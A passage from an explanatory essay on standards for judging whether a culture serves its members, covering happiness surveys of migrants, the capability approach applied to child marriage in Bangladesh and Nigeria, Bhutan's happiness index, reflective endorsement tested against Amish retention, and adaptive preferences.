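Even perfectly comparable answers would not show what culture contributes. Countries are not the same as cultures, and differences between countries account for less than 10% of the variation in answers to each of the three questions that Lomas and colleagues studied.

Helliwell and colleagues relate ladder scores to income, social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. The variation these six factors leave unexplained could overstate culture's effect, because it also includes response styles and everything else the model omits. It could also understate that effect, because generosity and social support are themselves partly cultural.

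Migrants offer a better test, because they keep their upbringing but leave their old government and economy behind. The World Happiness Report for 2018 compared the ladder scores of immigrants and locally born people in 117 countries. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of about 0.96, so countries with happier natives also had happier immigrants. Immigrants' scores still partly resembled those in their country of origin, an effect the report put at 10% to 25%.

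This suggests that most of the gap between countries on the ladder depends on where people live now, not on answering habits they learnt as children. It doesn't show that institutions matter and culture doesn't, because immigrants also adopt local customs. The pattern may differ for life satisfaction. In the figures from Lomas and colleagues, immigrants' average ladder scores vary between host countries almost as much as those of the locally born (standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.80), but their average life satisfaction varies only half as much (0.38 and 0.75). Perhaps life satisfaction depends more than the ladder score does on where people grew up, though the immigrant samples are small.

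The main weakness of all such comparisons is that migrants choose to go. They may be healthier or more ambitious than those who stay, they pick countries where they expect to do well, and the unhappiest may return home. A lottery removes much of this bias. New Zealand admits some Tongans by ballot, and Steven Stillman and colleagues compared applicants who won with those who lost. Migration greatly raised the winners' incomes and improved their mental health, but they reported being less happy. A result from one small country doesn't disprove the worldwide pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that moving to a richer country makes people feel better by every measure.

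### Whether satisfaction is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would float in a tank, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of these things. If so, a life can feel excellent and still lack something that matters.

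He used the example to argue against the view that only experiences matter, but it is also an objection to satisfaction scores. The woman in the tank would put herself on step 10 because she is wrong about what her life contains. More ordinary cases are easy to find. A mother may be content because she believes a ritual protects her children from measles, and she would be horrified to learn that it doesn't.

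One reply is that people refuse the machine because they dislike change or don't trust the technology. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, since nearly all of them should have left if only reality mattered to them. It doesn't refute the argument, because about half did leave, and they had no clear reason to give up a life they knew for one they didn't if only experience mattered.

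Another reply treats satisfaction as evidence of a good life, but not as all there is to one. Few real customs deceive people as thoroughly as the machine, and someone who says her life is going badly usually has a reason. Wayne Sumner went further and changed the theory, counting a person's satisfaction as well-being only if it is informed and her own, so that it doesn't depend on false beliefs or on values that others have drilled into her. The contented mother would fail the first condition, but an interviewer could find this out only by telling her the facts about measles and asking her again.

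## Measuring by capabilities and lists of goods

If a mother's ritual leaves her children unprotected against measles, many people would say that the family lacks something good, even if she is content. An observer using an objective list of such goods checks whether people have them, while one using the closely related capability approach checks what people are able to have.

### What goes on a list

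Derek Parfit gave objective-list theories their usual name in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He contrasted them with two other views of what is good for a person: having pleasant experiences and getting what she wants. His examples of possible goods included knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. The legal philosopher John Finnis had proposed seven basic goods a few years earlier: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

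A list of goods can account for losses that people don't notice themselves. If knowledge is on the list, a woman who never learned to read has missed something, even if nobody she knows can read and she has never thought about it.

The items are harder to justify. Most defenders appeal to intuitions about particular lives, and people with different intuitions write different lists (Finnis's includes religion, which is not among Parfit's examples). It also seems odd to say that beauty improves the life of a woman who has no interest in it. Parfit suggested that a good might count only when the person also wants or enjoys it. An observer could then still say that the contented mother is missing something, but the list would depend much more on people's attitudes.

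### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen began developing the capability approach in a 1979 lecture. He calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, her functionings. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, explains the difference by comparing Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule, with a famine victim. Their functionings were the same in that both were undernourished, but only Gandhi could have eaten.

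Income is a poor guide to capability, because people with the same income can do different things with it. Sen's example is a disabled person, who can do far less than an able-bodied person with the same money. Public health care, climate and disease matter too, and so does custom. If a wife earns her own money but her in-laws won't let her leave the house, she can't spend it at a clinic.

Sen applies the distinction to immigrants who want to keep their ancestral customs. He argues that there is a strong case for their freedom to do so, but that this doesn't mean any particular immigrant should. The capability standard therefore gives less weight to a custom's popularity than to whether the people who follow it could live differently.

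Capabilities leave out part of what people mean by freedom. Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who has already decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she wanted, but under compulsion. He concludes that the fairness of a process must be considered separately. Parents who force a 25-year-old to marry the man she would have chosen anyway wrong her in a way that a measure of outcomes would not capture.

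### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal to write one

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked with Sen on the approach but thinks that it needs a definite list. She argues that every government owes each citizen at least a threshold level of ten central capabilities:

- Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
- Bodily health: having good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
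- Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice about sex and reproduction.
- Senses, imagination and thought: using them in ways that an adequate education makes possible.
- Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger without fear stunting one's emotional development.
- Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life.
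- Affiliation: living with and for others, with self-respect and equal dignity.
- Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
- Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
- Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

This list covers political entitlements, so it is narrower than a full theory of what makes life good. According to Nussbaum (2014), people come to see why an item belongs on the list partly by looking at lives that lack it. The damage that sexual violence does, for example, shows why the law should protect women's bodily integrity.

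Sen accepts the use of lists and calls Nussbaum's "extremely useful" for setting out minimal rights, but he objects to theorists fixing one list for every purpose and all time, for three reasons. The right list depends on its purpose, so the Human Development Index, which he helped design, covers only a few basic things that available statistics can measure. It also depends on conditions. In 1947 India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but internet access has since become important too. Finally, public discussion can reveal neglected capabilities, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

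Anyone judging a custom has to choose which capabilities to consider, so Sen and Nussbaum are fairly close in practice. Their disagreement matters most where public discussion isn't free. If only husbands and elders speak at the village meeting, bodily integrity may never come up, and a fixed list like Nussbaum's protects against that omission.

### Applying the standard to early marriage

UNICEF's *Global polycrisis creating uphill battle to end child marriage* puts the number of girls who marry before 18 at 12 million a year. At least five of Nussbaum's capabilities are at stake, and each needs an indicator:

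| Capability | What early marriage may do | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | Bring on childbirth before a girl's body is ready | Check-ups and tetanus injections in pregnancy |
| Bodily integrity | Leave her less able to refuse sex or escape violence | Reports of violence at home |
| Senses, imagination and thought | End her schooling | Highest grade; whether she can read a newspaper |
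| Practical reason | Let others decide the course of her life | Whether she had a say in the match |
| Control over her environment | Put her money and movements under others' control | Whether in-laws took her money or kept her at home |

Even measuring how common child marriage is takes some care. A survey of girls under 18 would miss those who are still single but will marry before they turn 18. Our World in Data (2026) therefore uses the share of women aged 20 to 24 who married by 18.

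Most of these indicators record functionings, so they don't show whether a girl left school because she wanted to. To judge her capabilities, an observer also has to know who decided. In rural Bangladesh, the girl rarely did. *A Signal to End Child Marriage* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 1% of women in the comparison group said they could discuss the groom or the timing of marriage with their fathers, and only 10% said they could with their mothers.

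The observer then needs a fair comparison. In Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh, women who married after 15 had 1.3 more years of schooling than those who married younger. But the women who married later also had better-educated parents, and 54.5% of them had been in school at age nine, compared with 42.5% of those who married younger, a difference that early marriage can hardly explain.

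### Using first menstruation as a natural experiment

Field and Ambrus (2008), in *Early Marriage, Age of Menarche, and Female Schooling Attainment in Bangladesh*, got around this problem by using the age at which girls first menstruate. Families in Matlab generally kept a daughter off the marriage market until her first period and then tried to marry her quickly, so over 70% of first marriages took place within two years of it. Because the age of first menstruation varies largely for genetic reasons, it works somewhat like a lottery that makes some families wait longer than others.

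A study of 2,101 women aged 25 to 44, based on a 1996 survey, found that marriage came 0.74 years later for each year that first menstruation came later. Dividing the extra schooling associated with a year's later menstruation by the delay in marriage gives the effect of marrying a year later. Among the 1,012 women who had been in school at age nine, the extra schooling was about 0.15 years and the delay in marriage was 0.68 years, so marrying a full year later added about 0.22 years of schooling. It also raised the share who could read and write by 4.1 percentage points.

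The schooling estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 0.4 years. Women who married later were also more likely to get check-ups in pregnancy, even if they had not been in school at age nine, so schooling can't be the whole explanation.

The method depends on several assumptions, which Field and Ambrus tested as well as they could:

- **The age of first menstruation has no link with other causes of schooling.** Severe malnutrition can delay it, and hungry girls may also do worse at school. But women who matured early and late had similar heights, and their parents had similar wealth and education. If poverty did delay some girls, it would probably make the estimate too low. As a further check, the method found no effect of marriage age on whether girls were in school at eight, when there should be none.
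- **Menstruation affects schooling only through marriage.** Parents might take a girl out of school at puberty for the sake of modesty. Yet 75% of girls who were in school a year before they first menstruated stayed for at least two more years. Families also preferred to marry their daughters in order of age, so puberty should matter less for the marriage of a girl with several older sisters. Its effect on schooling was weaker for such girls as well, which is hard to explain if modesty was the reason.
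- **Women remember the age correctly.** Nobody kept records of it, but studies in other countries suggest that women usually recall it well.

These checks are fairly convincing, but the result applies to delays between the ages of about 11 and 16, so it is weak evidence of what a woman gains by marrying at 25 instead of 16.

Each year of delay in marriage also raised dowries, the payments a bride's family makes to the groom's, by about 11%, though this estimate is statistically weak. Field and Ambrus declined to say whether later marriage would make people better off overall, partly because parents make the decision and may not give full weight to their daughters' interests.

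### Trials that delayed marriage

Researchers have since run experiments in which they randomly chose which communities got help to delay marriage. J-PAL's *Financial Incentives and an Adolescent Empowerment Program to Reduce Child Marriage* describes one with 15,576 girls in 460 Bangladeshi communities. In some communities, families received cooking oil worth about $16 a year for as long as a daughter aged 15 to 17 stayed unmarried. Other communities got a programme of meetings and lessons for girls on subjects such as legal rights, negotiation and health. Some communities got both, and some got neither.

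The oil made girls 4.9 percentage points (17%) less likely to marry before 18. Those who were 15 at the start were 5 percentage points more likely than similar girls elsewhere to be in school four and a half years after the programme ended. The lessons added about two months of schooling but did not delay marriage, and they raised dowries by 6%.

Buchmann and colleagues explain this pattern by what a groom's family infers from a delay. Many grooms want an obedient wife but can't observe obedience before the wedding. If traditional girls tend to marry early, a girl who waits looks less traditional, so parents hurry even when they would rather wait. Where families could say they were waiting for the oil, delay stopped being a bad sign. The lessons may have made delay look worse, because they gave grooms more reason to suspect that a girl who waited had modern ideas.

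This may also be why dowries did not rise with the oil, though they seemed to rise with later marriage in Matlab. A family that waits alone pays a higher dowry because it is unusual, but it need not if many families wait together. Anyone judging the custom therefore has to decide whether to compare one girl with her neighbours or the whole village with a village where everyone marries later. The second comparison is much more favourable to delay.

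Lessons for girls did far better in northern Nigeria, where Cohen, Abubakar and Perlman (2023), in *Pathways to Choice*, tested girls' clubs that offered mentors, life skills and vocational training. CSDE's *Cohen Publishes Results of Community Intervention to Reduce Child Marriage in Nigeria* (2026) reports that 86% of the girls in the comparison group married, against 21% in the communities with the programme. The trial covered only 18 communities, but the difference is too large to dismiss. According to Nature Asia (2026), increased schooling accounted for roughly 30% of the drop in marriages, and changes in norms and community support mattered more.

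The Nigerian trial is better evidence that the practice of early marriage can change quickly than that early marriage does harm. The programme itself promoted girls' education, so any gain in schooling may not be due to later marriage.

### Combining the indicators

A custom can be bad for schooling and harmless for health. To reach one overall figure, an observer can use a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised for measuring poverty. She sets a minimum in each dimension, gives each dimension a weight, and decides what weighted share of the dimensions a person must lack before she counts as deprived overall. The index is

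H × A

where H is the share of people who count as deprived and A, the intensity, is the average share of dimensions that those people lack. Under practice X, 40% are deprived with an intensity of 0.5, which gives 0.20. Under practice Y, 60% are deprived with an intensity of 0.4, which gives 0.24, so Y is worse. Unlike a simple count of deprived people, the index rises if someone who is already deprived loses something more.

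The ranking depends on choices the observer has to make. Suppose there are five dimensions: health care, safety, a say at home, schooling and paid work. Of every 100 women under X, 20 lack health care and safety, and another 20 lack both of those and a say at home. Under Y, 60 lack schooling and paid work. Nobody else lacks anything.

| Weights | Cut-off | X | Y | Worse practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
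| 0.2 for each dimension | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Y |
| 0.2 for each dimension | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | X |
| Health care and safety 0.25 each, a say at home 0.2, schooling and work 0.15 each | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | X |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only women who lack three dimensions count, so Y gets a perfect score even though 60 of its women have neither schooling nor work. With the third set of weights, Y's score improves because its women lack the things that now count for less. The women's lives are the same in all three rows. An observer who reports only one row hides a large part of her judgement, and she should at least show whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

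### Whether the lists are Western

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote the best-known list, and universities and United Nations agencies run much of the research. Critics suspect that the goods presented as universal are really those of educated Westerners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports a related complaint from the philosopher Alison Jaggar, that Nussbaum pays too little attention to inequalities of power.

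Nussbaum replies that her items are deliberately general, so that each society can work out its own version, and that people with different religions can accept them for different reasons. Sen disputes the history behind the objection, noting that the Mughal emperor Akbar was defending religious freedom in Agra while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. He also points out that "foreign" criticisms often match those of dissidents inside a society, and says that calling imprisoned Iranian dissidents ambassadors of Western values adds insult to injury.

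The Bangladeshi evidence on early marriage supports Sen. Buchmann and colleagues found that women married at 18.4 on average, but parents gave 20 as the ideal age and the women gave 21. Some may have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. Still, an outsider who thinks 15 is too early to marry is apparently not imposing a foreign idea on the people interviewed.

Bhutan's king declared in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and a Bhutanese research centre later turned the idea into a survey. The resulting index gives equal weight to nine domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, cultural diversity, good governance, community vitality, ecology and living standards. Despite its name, most of the index is closer to an objective list than to a happiness score.

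The calculation inverts the Alkire–Foster method. People count as happy if they have enough in about two thirds of the weighted indicators. In 2010, 59.1% of people fell short of that threshold, and on average they lacked enough in 43.4% of the domains, so the index was 1 − (0.591 × 0.434), or 0.743. By 2022 it had risen to 0.781.

Health, education, community and political life appear in both the Bhutanese index and Nussbaum's list. This is some evidence that they aren't specifically Western concerns, though Alkire helped design the index, so the two lists are not independent. Other indicators are distinctively Bhutanese, including skill in thirteen traditional arts and crafts and observance of Driglam Namzha, the national code of dress and conduct.

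That code is also a reason not to trust a list merely because it is local. In the late 1980s the government enforced it on everyone, including the Nepali-speaking minority in the south. Conflict followed over the code and over citizenship, and roughly 100,000 Nepali speakers ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The index treats the code as a good, though many of them experienced it as coercion, and a survey of Bhutan's residents leaves out the refugees who never returned.

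### Whether the standard is paternalist

A list of goods implies that a person can be wrong about what is good for her, which sounds like an excuse for others to manage her life. This objection applies less to the capability approach than to a list of functionings, because the capability approach requires only that people be able to have each good. A nun who gives up sex and property has lost nothing by this standard, provided that she could have kept them.

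Nussbaum accepts that children are an exception. A girl of ten who is free to skip school may grow up unable to do much else, so adults may have to require schooling now to protect her capabilities later. When a girl marries at 15, someone else usually makes the decision. Giving her a say would leave her with more control over her life.

According to slides from the Center for Global Development (2026), bans on child marriage raise the average age at marriage, mostly by preventing the youngest marriages. But they can also push couples into informal unions, and adults can use them to undermine adolescents' choices. Field and Ambrus note that raising the legal age in Bangladesh by stages from 12 to 18 had almost no effect in the countryside except to encourage false entries on marriage documents. The failure of a ban like this doesn't show that child marriage is harmless.

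The charge of paternalism is harder to answer when the community making it sees the option itself as a danger. Strict religious parents may believe that a daughter who could easily leave is less likely to live well, even if she stays. The capability standard counts her ability to leave as a gain, so it isn't neutral between their way of life and a more liberal one.

### Trading one good against another

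Nussbaum holds that more of one capability can't make up for falling below the threshold in another, so good schools don't compensate a girl for violence at home. This standard identifies customs that fail people, but it doesn't rank X and Y, because both leave women below some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework more than a precise theory of well-being, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it to contain a formula.

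Sen thinks it is an advantage that weights must be chosen openly. National income also weights goods, by their market prices, but nobody has to defend those prices as a measure of what matters. Sen rejects any fixed order of importance, because food should come first where people are starving, while shelter may come first where they are well fed.

People often need less agreement than the objection assumes. In the example above, with the cut-off at 0.3 and a say at home at 0.2, X and Y tie when schooling and work together get 36% of the weight. Two people who would give them 40% and 60% can agree that Y is worse. Someone who would give them 30% will disagree, and the method can't show that she is mistaken.

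## Asking whether people would endorse their culture on reflection

An observer who weighs schooling against safety at home could let the culture's carriers decide how much each matters. The standard of reflective endorsement goes further and leaves the whole judgment to them, so that a culture serves its carriers if, after informed thought, they would conclude that it does.

People may approve of something only out of ignorance, so their present approval isn't enough. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns that it is poison. The Fore likewise approved of eating their dead without knowing that this spread kuru. Endorsement also differs from satisfaction. A monk may approve of the rules that make his life hard. A slave-owner who enjoys his life may condemn slavery once he thinks about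 it.

### Four procedures

The four philosophers below describe informed approval in different ways. None of them designed his procedure for judging whole cultures, but an observer can adapt each procedure to do so.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer it. An observer could apply this test to cultures by asking people who have lived in two of them which they prefer. Suitable judges are hard to find. Someone who leaves her village at 20 has known one way of life as a child and the other as an adult, so she is also comparing childhood with adulthood.

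**Brandt**, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started from a person's existing desires. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and avoids errors of logic, and the desires that survive count as rational. A father who wants his daughter married at 15 because he thinks early childbirth is safe might lose this desire. But if his upbringing had fixed the desire so firmly that no facts could shift it, the desire would still count as rational.

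Railton proposed in 1986 that we imagine an adviser for each person, a version of her who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On his account, something is good for the person if the adviser would want her actual self to want it, whether or not the adviser wants it for herself. For example, an adviser who can already read has no use for reading lessons, but she might want them for the woman she advises.

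In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person starts with her judgements about particular cases and the general principles she accepts, then revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit together. A mother may believe that daughters should obey their parents and that parents must not endanger their children. If she learns how dangerous childbirth is at 15, she has to limit the first principle or reconsider the second. She ends up with a revised version of her own tradition, and an observer can see how much of the original is left. In the wider form, she also considers the best arguments for rival views, including those of other cultures.

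### Rosati's objection

The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against theories that rely on an ideal adviser. She begins with hard choices, such as whether to live a secular or a religious life. Each life would turn the chooser into a different person with different values.

One of Norlin's (1995) two arguments is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the adviser may care about other things. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to be treated bluntly. If the real person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

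The other argument is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity each develop some feelings and stifle others. Each life takes a certain kind of person to appreciate fully, and anyone able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer one.

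An adviser comparing Amish life with life in Manhattan would need to know from the inside what it is like to believe that God forbids pride, and also what it is like to find that belief absurd. In a related objection, David Sobel argued in 1994 that if the adviser tried the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones, and that it is unclear whether she could avoid this by forgetting each life and then recovering all the memories at once.

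Critics have replied to both arguments:

- Norlin points out that Rosati hasn't proved the adviser impossible, only that imagining one leads to awkward problems. He adds that her arguments don't apply if "full information" means everything the person herself is capable of knowing.
- Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also narrows the theory. He argues that what the adviser could reasonably want for a person depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her.
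- Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's complaint that the theory ties people to their current motives. He counts a person's ideals among her motives, including her ideals about what kind of person to become.
- Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it.

Norlin's suggestion is probably the most useful in practice, because nobody can consult an all-knowing adviser. But what people can know depends partly on their education, so a culture that taught its daughters very little would face an easier test. Sarch's reply may defeat one of Rosati's arguments, but it also weakens the case for using endorsement at all, because if something can be good for people who could never care about it, their approval matters less.

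Rosati's objection also has less force against small comparisons. A woman comparing marriage at 16 with marriage at 25, in the same village and with the same religion, doesn't have to imagine becoming a completely different person. The test therefore works better for single customs than for whole cultures. For some pairs of cultures, the right conclusion may be that neither is better for a given person.

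### Whether the test is circular

People judge their culture with values they mostly learned from it. A girl who grew up believing that obedience is the highest virtue will probably approve of a culture that demands obedience, even after careful thought. Her culture may also have taught her how to think, since some traditions treat doubt as a sin and others as a duty.

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't take the ship into dry dock and start again. Similarly, a carrier can use some of her values to criticise others, even though she can't step outside everything she has learned. Ijaw parents, for example, could have used their other values to criticise the killing of twins.

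So a culture can fail the test by its own values, and the circularity doesn't make the test useless. But it does limit what an observer can learn when a culture passes. Two peoples who start with different values may both reflect carefully and approve of their own way of life, and the test can't rank one above the other.

The problem is worst if approval is what *makes* a culture good for its carriers, because a culture could then serve them simply by training them thoroughly enough to approve of it. It is less serious if approval is only evidence that the culture serves them in some other way. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people would approve of a culture that served them well and 70% would approve of one that served them badly, because people in both learned as children to admire their culture. One carrier's approval would then multiply the odds that the culture is good by only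 about 1.3, while one carrier's rejection would divide them by 3. Informed rejection is therefore stronger evidence than approval where upbringing encourages approval. The reverse might hold in a culture that taught its children to be ashamed of it.

### Estimating endorsement in practice

The cheapest method is a survey, like the one on what Bangladeshi women consider the ideal age at marriage. But an ordinary survey records present opinion, from people who may never have thought about the question or may want to please the interviewer. Political scientists such as Scott Althaus have tried to correct for ignorance by estimating what people would say if they knew as much as the best-informed people of similar age, sex and income. This assumes that knowledge is the only important remaining difference between the best-informed people and the rest, which is doubtful if people who dislike a custom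 are more likely to read about it.

**Deliberative assemblies** bring together a roughly representative group, give its members evidence and let them question experts and talk to each other. In a deliberative poll, a format James Fishkin developed, organisers also survey the participants before and after to see how their opinions change. Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in a referendum a year later, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. Ireland, a Catholic country, had long treated the ban as part of its identity, so this looks like people revising their own tradition.

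Assemblies have weaknesses too. The organisers choose the experts and the briefing papers, and confident speakers can sway the other members. A few weekends of discussion also can't show anyone what it is like to live differently.

The remaining method is to observe whether people leave when they can. Leaving is a serious decision, so it may be more informative than an answer to a stranger's question. But people also stay because leaving is expensive, or because they know little about life elsewhere.

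### What Amish retention shows

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology and live somewhat apart from their neighbours. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish and that retention, the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults, is at least 85%. The demographer Cory Anderson, whose data cover roughly 90% of the Amish population, also told Penn State that retention is about 85%.

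That is high by American standards. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox cradle retention in America stands at roughly 60%* (2026) cites a 2023–24 survey in which 70% of people raised Protestant were still Protestant, compared with 64% for Orthodox Christians and 56% for Catholics. But a Catholic who stops going to Mass can usually keep her family, friends and job, so these groups differ in more than their members' approval.

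Leaving the Amish has harsher consequences for people who have already joined the church. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, explain that those who never join can expect less contact with their families and less support. Those who join and later leave face excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off completely. An adult member's decision to stay is therefore much weaker evidence of approval than a young person's decision to join.

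Even the decision to join is hard to interpret. Let A be how good a young woman thinks Amish life would be for her, O how good she thinks life outside would be, and C the cost of getting there. She stays if

A > O − C

With A = 5, O = 7 and C = 3, she stays even though she prefers the other life. If part of C is a penalty her community imposes, it would be perverse to count her staying in the community's favour.

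Nobody is born a member of the Amish church, so young people must openly consent to join. Before deciding, they go through *rumspringa* ("running around"), which begins at 16, according to Amish America's *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)*. The political scientist Steven Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes it as a year or more in which they may break Amish rules and try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music. They learn something about non-Amish entertainment, but much less about non-Amish adulthood. Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, at about 14, so a girl can't easily find out whether she would have liked to be a nurse.

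A 2010 Econlib blog post argues that an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy knows what she is getting into, and that her consent is meaningful despite her upbringing. She probably does know what Amish marriage is like, but reflective endorsement also requires her to know what she is giving up. Mazie thinks that liberals who tolerate such groups greatly underestimate what it would take to give members a meaningful chance to leave, and that their liberal opponents underestimate how much intervention this would require.

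If ignorance of the outside world kept people in, retention should be highest in the most isolated groups, and it is. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that retention in Ohio in 2005 was 97% among the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish, 86% among the Old Order and 60% among the less strict New Order. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, says that seclusion and strict rules can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. He adds that children from more progressive families can leave more easily because they already live much like members of similar churches that allow cars. So the 97% may partly reflect that leaving is harder for the Andy Weaver Amish, though strict communities may also give people more of what they value.

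The history of one settlement suggests that ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Greksa and Korbin used a 1993 church directory to trace the adult children of families in the Geauga settlement in Ohio:

| Born | Men no longer Amish | Women no longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Contact with outsiders grew over much of this period. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of male heads of household who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, and more men worked in factories and construction. Many young women also had jobs outside the community before marriage. Yet families whose fathers worked in factories, lumber or construction were no more likely than farming families to have a child leave.

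Greksa and Korbin suggest that more contact helped young people judge both ways of life, and that most preferred their own. If so, this would be evidence of informed approval. But they note that the outside world had changed faster than the Amish had, which would make leaving a bigger step. The figures also have limits, because some of the youngest group may have left later, and the directory doesn't separate those who left before joining the church from those who left afterwards. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, found that non-farmers' children were 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children.

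When the eldest child in a Geauga family left, at least one younger child also left in 60.4% of families, compared with 15.1% when the eldest stayed. A sibling who has left can describe life outside, and can offer a bed and help finding work. If either the information or the practical help explains the difference, some of those who stay would leave if they knew more or if leaving were easier. But siblings also share parents, and in a few families most of the children left, so unhappy homes may explain much of the pattern.

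Mill would have wanted to hear from people who had lived both lives, but very few outsiders become Amish. According to Amish America's *Study*, Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 converts in nearly a century, not counting people from closely related churches or converts in Latin America, and many later left. High barriers to joining may partly explain the low number, so it isn't clear evidence against Amish life. Twenty-four of the converts belonged to a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English instead of German, so language alone may put off many others. People who grew up Amish and left are a much larger group of potential judges, but retention figures don't record what they think of either life.

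## Checking whether endorsement was shaped by lack of options

An Amish girl who leaves school at 14 may never want to become a nurse. Perhaps nursing wouldn't have suited her, or perhaps she never considered it because she knew it wasn't an option. In the second case, her contentment with Amish life is weaker evidence that Amish life serves her.

Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone has formed or shrunk it to fit restricted options. A check for adaptive preferences looks at the options a person lacked, unlike ideal-adviser tests, which correct for gaps in her knowledge. The check is difficult because nearly everyone learns to want roughly what is available, usually without harm.

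### What counts as adaptation

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" and discussed it at length in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Elster thought such preferences irrational because an unconscious process produces them.

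Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, such as the fox's decision that the grapes he can't reach are sour, from preferences people form by deliberately learning to like what they have or by learning from experience. If somebody lowers the vine, the fox should want the grapes again. A woman who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the village is less likely to change her mind when she can afford to move.

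His account fits people who once wanted something and talked themselves out of it, but many poor people never had the chance to want it. Amartya Sen was more concerned with the second group. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him as writing that hardship affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A hungry and sick person may therefore be happy if she has learned to enjoy small mercies, which is one of Sen's reasons for not measuring well-being by happiness.

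Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something they could change. Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation of desires to what is possible. For example, a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off. She relies on her list of capabilities to separate good adaptation from bad, and in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) she admits that the list includes things "that even today many women do not pursue".

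The philosopher Serene Khader disagrees with Elster that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing.
- We believe that she might give it up after examining it and living under better conditions.

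Suppose a woman eats after the men and thinks this is right. Elster would ask whether she once wanted more food and unconsciously persuaded herself that she didn't. Sen would ask whether she is undernourished despite being content. Khader would also ask whether she would change her mind if the family had enough food and she had a chance to think about the custom. If she eats last but eats well, Khader has no reason to call her preference adaptive, however she formed it.

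### Widows and widowers in Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen reports that 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero.

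Widows in India at that time were often worse fed and worse cared for than men, so poor health was probably not almost 20 times rarer among them. Sen infers that many of them had come to regard their condition as normal.

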